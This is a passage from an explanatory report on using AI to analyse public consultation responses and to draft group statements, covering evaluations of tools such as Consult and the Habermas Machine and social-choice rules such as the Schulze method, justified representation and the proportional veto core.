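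For the second step, the department uses a score called F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the analysts' themes that the tool also assigned, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that the analysts also assigned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a resident's letter is about parking and deliveries, and the tool labels it only "parking", recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

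| Result | Analysts worked independently | Analysts edited the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the analysts' main themes that the tool found | 75% (124 of 165) | 90% (of 480) |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because they come from largely different sets of responses and the developers improved the tool along the way. But the department warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a starting point, so the independent analysts are the better guide to what the tool misses. On individual questions, the tool found between 57% and 85% of their themes. Half of the tool's themes matched none of theirs. Some of these may have been real themes that the analysts overlooked or thought too minor to list, and others may have been inventions, but the evaluation does not separate the two.

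Consult's headline result has a similar problem. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the government team that develops the tool, covers a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The F1 score, a measure of agreement, was 0.82 between Consult and a reviewer but only 0.71 between two reviewers. The team concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. However, all the reviewers were editing Consult's own labels, so even a mediocre tool would be likely to get such a result. Suppose two reviewers each correct a different 20 of the same 100 responses. Each agrees with the tool on 80, but they agree with each other on only 60. The median review also took just 19 seconds.

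Reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, which suggests that Consult's errors were mostly omissions. They also marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as making a real point that no theme on the list covered. The team found that the edits barely changed the ranking of themes, but its check left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, which could easily include a minority's concerns.

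Both teams also looked for bias against particular groups. Consult did about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability. The Department for Transport found no consistent differences by age, education, ethnicity or language, but its data included only seven people without formal qualifications and eleven aged 70 or over, too few to analyse. The department tested only how the tool assigned themes, not whether some groups' concerns were less likely to be included in the list of themes.

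Other tools have similar headline figures. The UK government reported an F1 of 0.76 for Consult's first live test, on a Scottish consultation, and the University of Bath reported 92% agreement with human-coded results for its tool DECOTA. Results from 2026 are more mixed. Najera and colleagues compared their models' choices from the nutrition experts' list with human labels for 150 comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human theme 70% of the time and Mistral Medium only 41%. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), by the British housing ministry's MHCLG Digital, reports that councils that piloted a tool called PlanAI found it useful for large volumes of responses but no replacement for officers' expertise.

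### Links, counts and corrections

An official can catch distorted or invented claims if each claim links to its source comments. The word-for-word quotations in Bertaglia and colleagues' system allow this check. The transport department's tool also gives a written reason for creating or merging each theme. Users said they valued these explanations, but the department did not measure whether they helped users find more errors. To catch omissions, an official needs links from every comment to the claims that cover it, and can then read the comments that have no link. Consult assigns themes to every response, but in the evaluation only the human reviewers could choose "none of the above".

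Putting a count beside each claim helps readers judge how much weight to give it. "Three residents mentioned noise" is harder to misread than "residents mentioned noise". The Department for Transport also gives a range for each theme's share, which it calculates by drawing 1,000 random samples from the analysed responses and measuring how much the share varies. This range does not account for the tool's mistakes. The developers had hoped to use the models' confidence in each label to show where mistakes were likely, but that confidence was extremely high every time, even for labels that reviewers thought were wrong. Precise counts can also mislead because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so respondents may not represent the public. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases like "a dominant view" to exact percentages.

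To reduce omissions, the department's tool shuffles the responses and goes through them several times, so that no response is always in the middle. It also searches separately for rare themes that could matter for policy. The department found that repeated passes improved the list of themes. Reviewers accepted most of the rare themes, but they started from the tool's list, so their approval is weak evidence that the list was complete.

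The department also has people read a random sample of responses before they approve the list. The sample is more likely to miss a rare concern than a common one. If 5% of responses raise a concern, the chance that a sample of n responses misses it is 0.95ⁿ, so 59 responses give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 1% raise it, reviewers need to read 299 for the same chance. Reviewers took one to five hours per 100 responses, so reading 299 would take about three to fifteen hours for each question.

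A human reader can also notice things that several models miss. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 comments, look at the four models' labels and then revise. The person changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones were interpretations that neither the person nor the models had given in the first round. The researchers did not test whether these labels were better, and another reader might have chosen differently.

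Participants can spot omissions easily because they know what they wrote and don't have to read everyone else's letters. In none of these evaluations could they correct the results before officials used them, so there is little evidence on how well this would work. With forty residents, it would be easy to try. The council could send them the draft page, ask how well it reflects their opinion, as DeliberationBank's judges were asked, and allow a week for corrections. With 50,000 respondents, it could ask a random sample, plus everyone whose response received no theme. The replies would probably come mostly from people with the time and confidence to object, so the council shouldn't take silence as approval.

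## How does a model write a statement that a divided group will endorse?

A group statement has to be one that both the shopkeeper and the cyclist would endorse, whereas a summary of the residents' letters can simply report their disagreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested how well the Habermas Machine can write such a statement, using experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named the machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

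### Inside the Habermas Machine

Participants never talk to one another. The machine works like a mediator who meets each side separately before proposing anything, an approach called caucus mediation.

Suppose five of the forty residents try it. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A generative model drafts 16 candidate statements from all five opinions. A smaller, personalised reward model then predicts how far each resident would agree with each draft. Sorting these predictions produces a predicted ranking of the 16 drafts for each resident, and a voting rule picks the winner before any resident has seen a draft.

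The program repeats this simulated election with fresh drafts, and the residents see the winners. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gives the number of finalists as four and asks whether that is enough. The residents rank the finalists, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings. Each resident then writes a private critique of the winner. The program adds the critiques to the original opinions and repeats the whole process, and the residents then choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques.

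Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The developers fine-tuned the generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the reward model on participants' rankings, which they split into pairs and fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

chance that a resident prefers draft x to draft y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rₓ − rᵧ)))

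Here rₓ and rᵧ are the reward model's scores for the two drafts. If the scores are equal, a resident has a 50% chance of preferring either draft, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring draft to 73%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so it predicts which draft a resident would prefer but not whether the resident would accept either of them.

The machine writes statements of agreement because its developers chose that goal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make it describe the group's disagreements instead.

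### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the drafts in pairs. If one draft beats each of the others, it wins, as "Saturdays only" did among the forty residents. Sometimes no draft does. Suppose that draft A closes the street on Saturdays, B makes it one-way and C lowers the speed limit, and the five residents rank them like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
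|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 and 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2, so every draft loses once. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins. B lost to A directly, but B beat C and C beat A, which makes a chain from B to A. A chain's strength is the number of residents on the winning side of its narrowest win. One draft ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

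| Pair | Strongest chain from the first | Strongest chain back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 3 | B beats C, C beats A: 3 | Level |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 3 | C beats A: 3 | Level |
| B and C | B beats C: 4 | C beats A, A beats B: 3 | B ranks higher |

C drops out because B ranks above it. A and B tie for first, so the software has to break the tie, for example with a random draw. With five voters and three drafts, a circle like this always ends in a tie for first, because there are too few votes for one win to be narrower than the other two.

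Two more residents could settle it. If one votes like residents 1 and 2 and the other like resident 5, A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. A's chains to B and C then have strength 5 and the chains back have strength 4, so A wins, and the rule in effect sets aside C's win over A, the narrowest of the three results.

A model that writes 16 drafts from the same opinions may well repeat itself, so Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three of the five residents want the Saturday closure, the other two want the one-way street, and the model has worded the Saturday closure in three ways. If each supporter has a different favourite wording, a count of first choices gives each wording one vote and the one-way street two, so the less popular plan wins. Under the Schulze method, each Saturday wording beats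 the one-way street by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. The method does not guarantee the two outvoted residents any influence, which is why *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes a different rule.

### Average approval or the least satisfied member

The machine's predecessor from 2022 combined scores instead of rankings. Bakker and colleagues also had 16 drafts to choose from, but they picked the winner with a formula from welfare economics:

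W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Each u is one participant's predicted agreement, n is the number of participants, and α sets how much extra weight low scores get. When α is 0, W is the average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group, so the least satisfied member's score increasingly determines the result. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

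| Draft | Predicted agreement (1 to 7) | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 4.74 | 1 |
| Saturday closure | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4.78 | 4 |

A convener who wants the highest average agreement would choose full closure here, and one who wants to protect the least satisfied resident would choose Saturdays. But when Bakker and colleagues compared these two goals in an experiment, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. Their explanation is that the statements chosen for the highest average already reflected minority views. A model trained to find agreement may rarely write anything as lopsided as the full closure in the table.

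In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues favor rankings because averaging scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. A shopkeeper who calls the closure a catastrophe could pull down its average score, but in a ranking he can only put it last. Rankings also hide real differences in strength of feeling, so the wheelchair user's need to park near the pharmacy counts for no more than someone else's mild preference about benches.

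### Do people endorse the statements?

The 2022 system could often write a statement that a divided group would accept. In about half of the discussions, participants started on different sides of the question. In 41% of these, everyone agreed at least "somewhat" with one or more of the model's statements.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the model's statements only because they were sensible and well written, whatever the group thought. They secretly left some participants' opinions out of the model's input. Those participants rated the quality of the resulting statements about the same as the others did, but agreed with them less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The effect was modest, but it shows that the statements depended on what the group had written.

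Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine against human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. The mediators got some training and the promise of a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members then compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

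The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the analysis adjusted for length, so length explains at most part of the preference. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, and thought they captured the majority's view better. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

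The result is weak evidence about professional mediators, because the human mediators were ordinary participants with brief training. The groups also could not critique the human's statement, so the study compared only first drafts. A second attempt might help a good mediator either more or less than it helps the machine. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, because it took seconds while the human mediators took several minutes for just five opinions.

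Revision improved the machine's own statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the winning revised statement to the original winner in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

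People can endorse a statement without agreeing with the policy it describes. The shopkeeper could endorse "most of us want a Saturday closure, but the shopkeepers are worried about deliveries" and still oppose the closure. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a text because they see it as the outcome of a fair process. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may also trust the machine for the wrong reasons, because they see it as objective and misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method.

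### Which part matters most?

Tessler and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the machine to measure what each contributed. They report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. In the 2022 system, by contrast, fine-tuning the drafting model raised agreement by 0.40 on the scale of Bakker and colleagues' regression, while picking the best of 16 drafts added only 0.12. One possible reason for the difference is that the later reward model learned from more people's judgements, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

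The reward model's mistakes are especially important if the simulated election matters most. Tessler and colleagues warn that such a model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The simulated election would in effect count such a resident as having someone else's preferences. The paper suggests showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct the errors, which a group of five could do in a few minutes.

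In 2024, the machine's specially trained models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general model working from a prompt alone. General models have improved a lot since then, and *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that relies on prompts. Each user's AI agent interviews them, writes an opinion for them, can propose group statements, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement.

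Low and colleagues compared these winners with statements from nine other methods, using the same ten deliberations and Gemini 3 Flash. Two other models acted as judges, estimating from each user's profile whether a method's statement represented that user better than one Gemini had written in a single step. They also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

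| Method | Win rate against the single-step statement (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank the drafts | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 drafts, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model writes a single statement, with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The second method is the closest to the Habermas Machine, and it lost to a single request to the same model. This is only limited evidence against the machine's design, because the prompt asked for drafts that took distinct policy directions, which may have left few that blended the users' views, and the method counted the rankings by a different rule from the machine's. The judges are also doubtful substitutes for people, since one gave the third method a win rate of 26% and the other 87%.

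The trade-off in the last column is more believable because it held for both judges. The statements that represented users best were vague. "The street should work for everyone" would offend none of the forty residents, but it wouldn't tell the council what to do on Saturday morning. Tessler and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the size of the group. For 1,000 residents, they propose finding agreement at 100 virtual tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters, with every intermediate statement open to inspection. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one, which suggests that few people would inspect the intermediate statements.

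Another method protects the least satisfied member while the model is writing. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat each token as a group decision. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of choices made one after another.) They represent each participant with a language model, such as one prompted with the participant's opinion, and calculate the probability that this model would write each token. A participant's score for a statement is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The program searches for the statement whose lowest score from any participant is as high as possible.

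In Blair and Larson's tests, this gave the worst-off participant a better score than the Habermas Machine did. But models did the scoring here too, and a text someone would be likely to write is different from one they would accept. For example, the shopkeeper might agree to "close the street on Saturdays" even though he would never write it.

### From consensus to compromise

A system that looks for consensus can succeed by leaving out whatever people disagree about. A compromise has to settle the disputed point, and each side must prefer the result to no agreement. The Habermas Machine's rankings can't show whether each side does, because people rank the drafts only against one another. The shopkeeper's favourite draft might still be worse for him than leaving the street alone. A council could fix this by adding "leave the street as it is" to the list. If the shopkeeper ranked the winning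 draft below that option, the draft would not be a compromise for him.

Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, had a model directly write compromises between pairs of opinions about public places. In one pair, the first person felt safe in their neighbourhood because of its close community, and the second felt unsafe in a local park after dark and wanted cameras and more security. One proposed compromise was for neighbours to take turns hosting evening activities in the park.

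Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, wrote the compromises. With a simple prompt, it often favoured one side. In the best method, it listed both people's suggestions, looked for what they shared and drafted a compromise. A separate model, trained on pairs of personal stories and opinions, then scored the draft's "empathic similarity" to each opinion. Claude used the two scores to revise its draft, and repeated this several times.

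Fifty people then rated four compromises for each pair of opinions. Two of the four came from the feedback method, and these were the raters' first choice 37% and 40% of the time, compared with 18% for step-by-step reasoning without feedback and 5% for the simple prompt.

Each rater judged from a viewpoint that the researchers had assigned, which is easier than giving up something of one's own. The raters also didn't compare the compromises with leaving the place as it was, so the study measured how acceptable the proposals seemed but not whether they met the definition of a compromise. The method is also flawed because it selects the candidate with the smallest gap between its two similarity scores. A proposal that scores 0.2 with both sides therefore beats one that scores 0.8 and 0.7, although both sides would probably prefer the second.

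The zone of possible agreement is negotiators' term for the set of deals that every side prefers to no deal. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes a method for calculating this zone clause by clause. In one experiment, a language model searched published surveys of Israelis and Palestinians for arguments about the clauses of a possible agreement. If 69% of Palestinians were satisfied with a prisoner release, that clause received support of strength 0.69. A program checked that each quoted statement appeared word for word in its source. The method lets a mediator make a first estimate of the zone without new fieldwork, but the share of people who like a clause is a poor measure of what they would give up for it.

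### Building a majority one merger at a time

The forty residents may be unable to agree on a single compromise even when a majority could form gradually. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) model this process in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*. Each person starts as a coalition of one, with an ideal text represented as a point in space. An AI mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text that lies between theirs. In the basic version, members accept the proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. This rule compares the proposal with having no agreement, which the Habermas Machine does not do. Those who accept form a new coalition, and the process stops once a coalition contains a majority.

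Briman and colleagues give an example with three people, A, B and C, whose ideals lie at distances of 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. B and C are only 2 apart, so the mediator proposes the point halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. Both accept, and since two out of three is a majority, the process ends without a vote from A. But A's ideal is 3 away from B's, so the proposal is at most 4 away from A, while the status quo is 9 away. A would have accepted too, so the group could have reached unanimity by asking one more question.

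The mediator also gives larger coalitions more weight. When a coalition of three merges with one person, the mediator aims for a point three-quarters of the way from that person's position to the coalition's.

To try this with real text, Briman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write each simulated participant's ideal sentence on how to deal with global warming. To merge two coalitions, the model wrote ten sentences combining their positions, and the program chose the one whose embedding was closest to the target point. With the best prompt, a majority formed after an average of 4.8 proposals. It took an average of 7.5 proposals when the model wrote only one sentence per merger, and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences. Some runs had not produced a majority after 10,000 proposals. In those runs, participants never accepted a proposal that was worse for them than the status quo, and they could leave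 a coalition only if enough of its members approved.

These numbers measure how quickly simulated participants converge, and the simulation makes convergence easy. It uses the distance between embeddings to represent preferences, although opposite opinions can have similar embeddings. Every ideal sentence also proposed a way to deal with global warming, so no simulated participant opposed the goal itself, unlike some of the shopkeepers.

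## Can a selection rule guarantee minorities a say?

Under the Schulze method, a bare majority can override everyone else. How far the Habermas Machine's statements reflect minority opinions therefore depends largely on what its models happen to write, and Tessler and colleagues measured this. Participants disagreed at the outset in about 77% of the discussions in their main experiments, and the minority side made up 29% of the members on average. For each question, the researchers drew an axis through the text embeddings from "agree" to "disagree" and located every opinion and group statement on it. They then estimated the weight w in this formula:

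position of the statement = w × position of the minority + (1 − w) × position of the majority

The minority's weight, w, was 0.29 in the first statements, the same as its share of the members, and 0.36 in the revised statements, so the critiques moved the text towards the minority. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement would land at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28.

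These figures are averages, so they don't guarantee any particular group a say. An average weight of 0.36 could mean that some minorities get twice that weight and others get none. The axis also measures only how far a text is for or against something. The wheelchair user who has to park near the pharmacy may be neither for nor against closing the street, and a statement could leave out the parking without changing its position on the axis.

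In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, researchers first define a guarantee that must hold for every group, whatever its members want, and then look for a rule that meets it. The council can guarantee that every large enough set of residents will find its opinion in a published statement, provided it is willing to publish several. If it wants a single statement, it can give each such set a veto.

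### A statement for every large enough group

The best-known guarantee of this kind is justified representation, which comes from research on electing committees. Here, statements take the place of candidates. If the council wants four statements from forty residents, that is one for every ten people. Justified representation then requires that whenever ten or more residents all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of a statement that was selected.

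That guarantee is weak, since the other nine may get nothing. It can also leave most of the list unconstrained. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes a list of seven statements in which two very popular ones are enough to satisfy the guarantee, so the other five could be anything.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a stronger version, called balanced justified representation. It uses ratings instead of plain approval. Let n be the number of participants, k the number of statements on the list, and uᵢ(α) the rating that participant i gives to statement α. The list satisfies the condition if there is a way to match every participant i to one listed statement, ω(i), with n/k participants per statement (rounded up or down), so that no set of participants S, statement α and rating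 θ meet all of these conditions:

- S has at least n/k members
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

This means that if all the members of a group big enough to deserve a statement rate some statement at θ or higher, at least one of them must end up with a statement they rate at θ or higher. The statement they all rate that highly can be any text that somebody could write, whether or not anyone has written it.

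Here is a small case with six residents, a list of two, and ratings from 0 to 6. Each statement should represent three people.

| Statement | Ratings by residents 1 to 6 | Total | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street on Saturdays | 6, 5, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 19 | 5 |
| The street should work for everyone | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Keep the street open and add a crossing | 0, 0, 1, 4, 6, 5 | 16 | 4 |

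If the council publishes the two statements with the highest totals, those will be the Saturday closure and the platitude. Residents 4, 5 and 6 can then object, because they are half the group, they all rate the crossing at 4 or more, and none of them rates either published statement above 3.

Fish and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by sending a model two kinds of query. For a discriminative query, the model has to predict how a given participant would rate a given statement. For a generative query, it has to produce the statement, out of all possible ones, whose r-th highest rating within a set of people is as high as possible. With r = 3, the answer in the table is the Saturday closure. The algorithm adds it to the list, removes the three residents who rate it highest, and repeats the generative query for the other three. With only three people left, the third-highest rating is the lowest.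 It is 0 for the Saturday closure, 3 for the platitude and 4 for the crossing, so the algorithm adds the crossing second.

The proof that this always works is by contradiction. Suppose a set of n/k people has a valid complaint about some statement at rating θ. Just before the algorithm removed the first of them, the whole set remained, so there was a statement that n/k of the remaining people rated at θ or higher. The generative query must have returned a statement at least as good by that measure, and everyone the algorithm removed with it rated it at θ or higher. The first person removed from the set therefore has no complaint, so the set has none either.

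Fish and colleagues give each person a claim to one statement that expresses their opinion well. They argue that basing this claim on a person's average agreement with the whole list would lead to vague, inoffensive statements.

### How many opinions does the model have to read at once?

A generative query needs a prompt that describes everyone it covers, which is a problem with 50,000 people. Covering fewer people shortens the prompt, but Fish and colleagues proved that if each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) participants, no algorithm can guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries it makes. With forty residents (n) and four statements (k), an algorithm limited to queries about seven or fewer people cannot provide that guarantee.

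Prompts that each cover an eighth of the participants don't help much either. With n participants and k statements, an algorithm may need at least (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) such prompts, which is about 6.9 million for 1,000 participants and five statements.

The proofs rely on a case in which every small set of people has a statement that they like and nobody else does. These statements hide the ones with broad support. Real opinions have more structure. For example, someone who opposes the closure probably also opposes the one-way system. Fish and colleagues measure this structure with a number d, the size of the largest set of participants in which every subset has a statement that its members, and no others in the set, rate above some threshold. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, d is 4.

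When d is finite, the algorithm can show the model a random sample of participants. The sample has to grow in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, but its size doesn't depend on n. For five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the required sample is about 12,000 multiplied by an unspecified constant. The result is therefore useful for a national consultation but not for a town. A town hardly needs to sample, since Tessler and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could take in a thousand opinions in one prompt.

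### Five statements for a hundred people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested their method on Americans' opinions about abortion. A hundred people answered open questions and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-point scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, then answered the method's queries.

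It predicted ratings fairly well. On statements whose ratings the researchers had held back, it was off by 0.93 points on average and correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs with different ratings. It was worse at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They generated several candidates and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

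Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed unease about abortion but supported legal access to it in cases of special hardship. The researchers showed the list to a new sample of 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

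That is a good result, but much of it doesn't depend on the algorithm. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three rated their statement below "well". Matching people to statements after they have rated all of them also raises the scores of both lists.

The researchers then looked for groups whose members could all have done better, in the sense of the definition, with a single statement from the other list. At most five people could have done better with a statement from the simpler list, and at most nine could have done better than under the simpler list with a statement from the other one. A valid complaint required twenty people, so neither list failed, but each was tested against only five of all the statements that someone could write.

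In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample to compare three ways of summarising a discussion by selecting a few of the comments people had written. The first was Polis's clustering, the second used social choice theory to try to represent all perspectives, and the third used argumentation theory to avoid comments that contradict each other within a perspective. Participants consistently felt that the social choice method represented their concerns better than Polis. This is the most direct evidence that people notice the difference between selection methods, though feeling represented in a summary is not the same as having influenced a decision. Venkat also concludes that the social choice method needs more theoretical work before it suits real deliberations.

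Two studies used data from Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on a few of one another's. One of them, *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), ranked comments about campus protests and found that requiring justified representation significantly improved representation without lowering other measures of conversational quality. The paper also proves that the requirement reduces quality only slightly when opinions fall into a few clusters.

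Hafid and colleagues compared more rules and found that none was best by every democratic criterion. One difficulty is that a proportional list can still make the same point twice. For lists of up to about five statements, their own rule, which selects for both representation and variety, achieved the best compromise between the two.

### Sharing out the words

Counting statements is a crude way to measure a list's length, since one statement may be a slogan and another a page long. In a sequel subtitled *The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give the list a budget of B words and let any group of participants claim a share proportional to its size. A statement of c words then needs the support of cn/B of the n participants, rounded up.

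If forty residents share 200 words equally, each resident's share is five words. Ten shopkeepers can together claim a statement of up to fifty words. The wheelchair user can claim a five-word statement on her own, such as "Keep disabled parking near pharmacy", unless the statement assigned to her already satisfies her equally well.

A list of statements can also give a minority too much weight. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who share one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A list with one equally long statement for each opinion leaves nobody out, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. Under their rule, the majority's opinion gets nine-tenths of the words.

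The sequel also covers what happens when the model's answers are wrong. If predicted ratings can be off by up to β points, and the model's drafts can fall short of the target rating by up to δ points, the guarantee protects only people who could gain more than 2β + δ points from another statement. If the model finds drafts with only 80% of the support that the best possible draft would have, the guarantee no longer covers the ten shopkeepers, because a group then needs thirteen members. No algorithm can improve on the 2β + δ, and the limit on group size is close to the best possible.

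The 0.93 from the abortion trial can't be used for β in this formula, because it is an average and β has to cover the worst error. A resident whom the model badly misreads gets very little from it, even if the model is usually right.

Boehmer and colleagues tested a working version, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, given a separate set of prompts, judged the results. PROSE's lists scored between 3.39 and 3.87 out of 6, higher on every data set than the four alternatives. By GPT-4o's ratings, between 5% and 19% of the rival statements that the researchers tried still broke the promise, compared with 13% to 68% for the alternatives. No people rated the lists, so some of these violations may be GPT-4o's errors.

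### A veto over a single statement

A list can include four conflicting statements about the shopping street, but the council still has to make the harder decision of whether to open the street on Saturday morning. For choosing a single statement, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* uses the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this concept, a group's power to block a draft grows with its size. A group with 30% of the members can block a draft if they all prefer the same set of other drafts to it, and that set contains more than 70% of all drafts. The core is the set of drafts that no group can block.

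With ten members and ten drafts, the numbers look like this:

| Members who object | Other drafts that they must all prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (impossible, since there are only nine others) |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 |

Suppose seven of ten members rank draft A first, while the other three all prefer the same eight drafts to A. The Schulze method selects A, because A beats every other draft by at least 7 to 3. The veto core excludes A. If the three agreed on only seven drafts they preferred to A, they could not block it.

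The core always contains at least one draft when the number of drafts is finite, so the vetoes cannot cause deadlock. With ten members and ten drafts, one way to find such a draft is for nine of the members to take turns striking out their least favourite of the drafts that remain. Three members could have a valid complaint about the survivor only if they all preferred the same eight drafts to it, which would leave one draft that any of them could like less. But at least two of the three had a turn, and each struck out a different draft that they liked less than the survivor, so they cannot have a valid complaint. Which draft survives can depend on who goes first.

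A lone dissenter has no veto in this example. With eleven drafts and ten members, each member could block the draft they ranked last, so having more drafts can give individuals some power.

Polis's score for agreement across groups protects a minority only if the software has reported it as a group. The veto core covers every possible set of members, including people whom no opinion map would group together.

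### Ninety-nine neutral drafts and one insult

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* describes a case where the Schulze method's protection against vote-splitting does harm. A model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. One of its hundred drafts is an insult, and the members regard the 99 neutral ones as interchangeable.

If 51 of a hundred members prefer the insult, it beats every neutral draft by 51 to 49 and wins. The result would be the same with one neutral draft instead of 99. Under the veto core, the other 49 members can block the insult, and even two of them could. The 49 prefer 99% of the drafts to the insult, and the threshold for a group of their size is just over 51%.

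A language model can go on writing drafts for ever, so the paper replaces the number of drafts with their share of what the model would produce. It also adds a margin, ε. A set of participants T can block a draft if they all prefer a set of drafts S to it and

share of S in the model's output > 1 − |T|/n + ε

A larger ε makes blocking harder. With ε = 0.05, a group of 30% can block a draft only if it prefers more than 75% of the model's output to that draft. The margin ε must be above zero because, with infinitely many possible drafts, there may be another draft that everyone prefers to each one, which would leave the core empty.

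The algorithm for this version draws a batch of drafts, then repeatedly picks a random participant to strike out their least favourite until only one draft is left. The number of drafts and questions it needs grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of participants. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can work with substantially fewer in the worst case.

For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many questions. About thirty drafts are enough for the same chance of including a suitable one, and the rest are needed to identify it. No council will ask residents to pick their least favourite of 10,000 drafts, so in practice a model would have to predict their answers, or the council would have to accept a smaller sample, which the proof does not cover.

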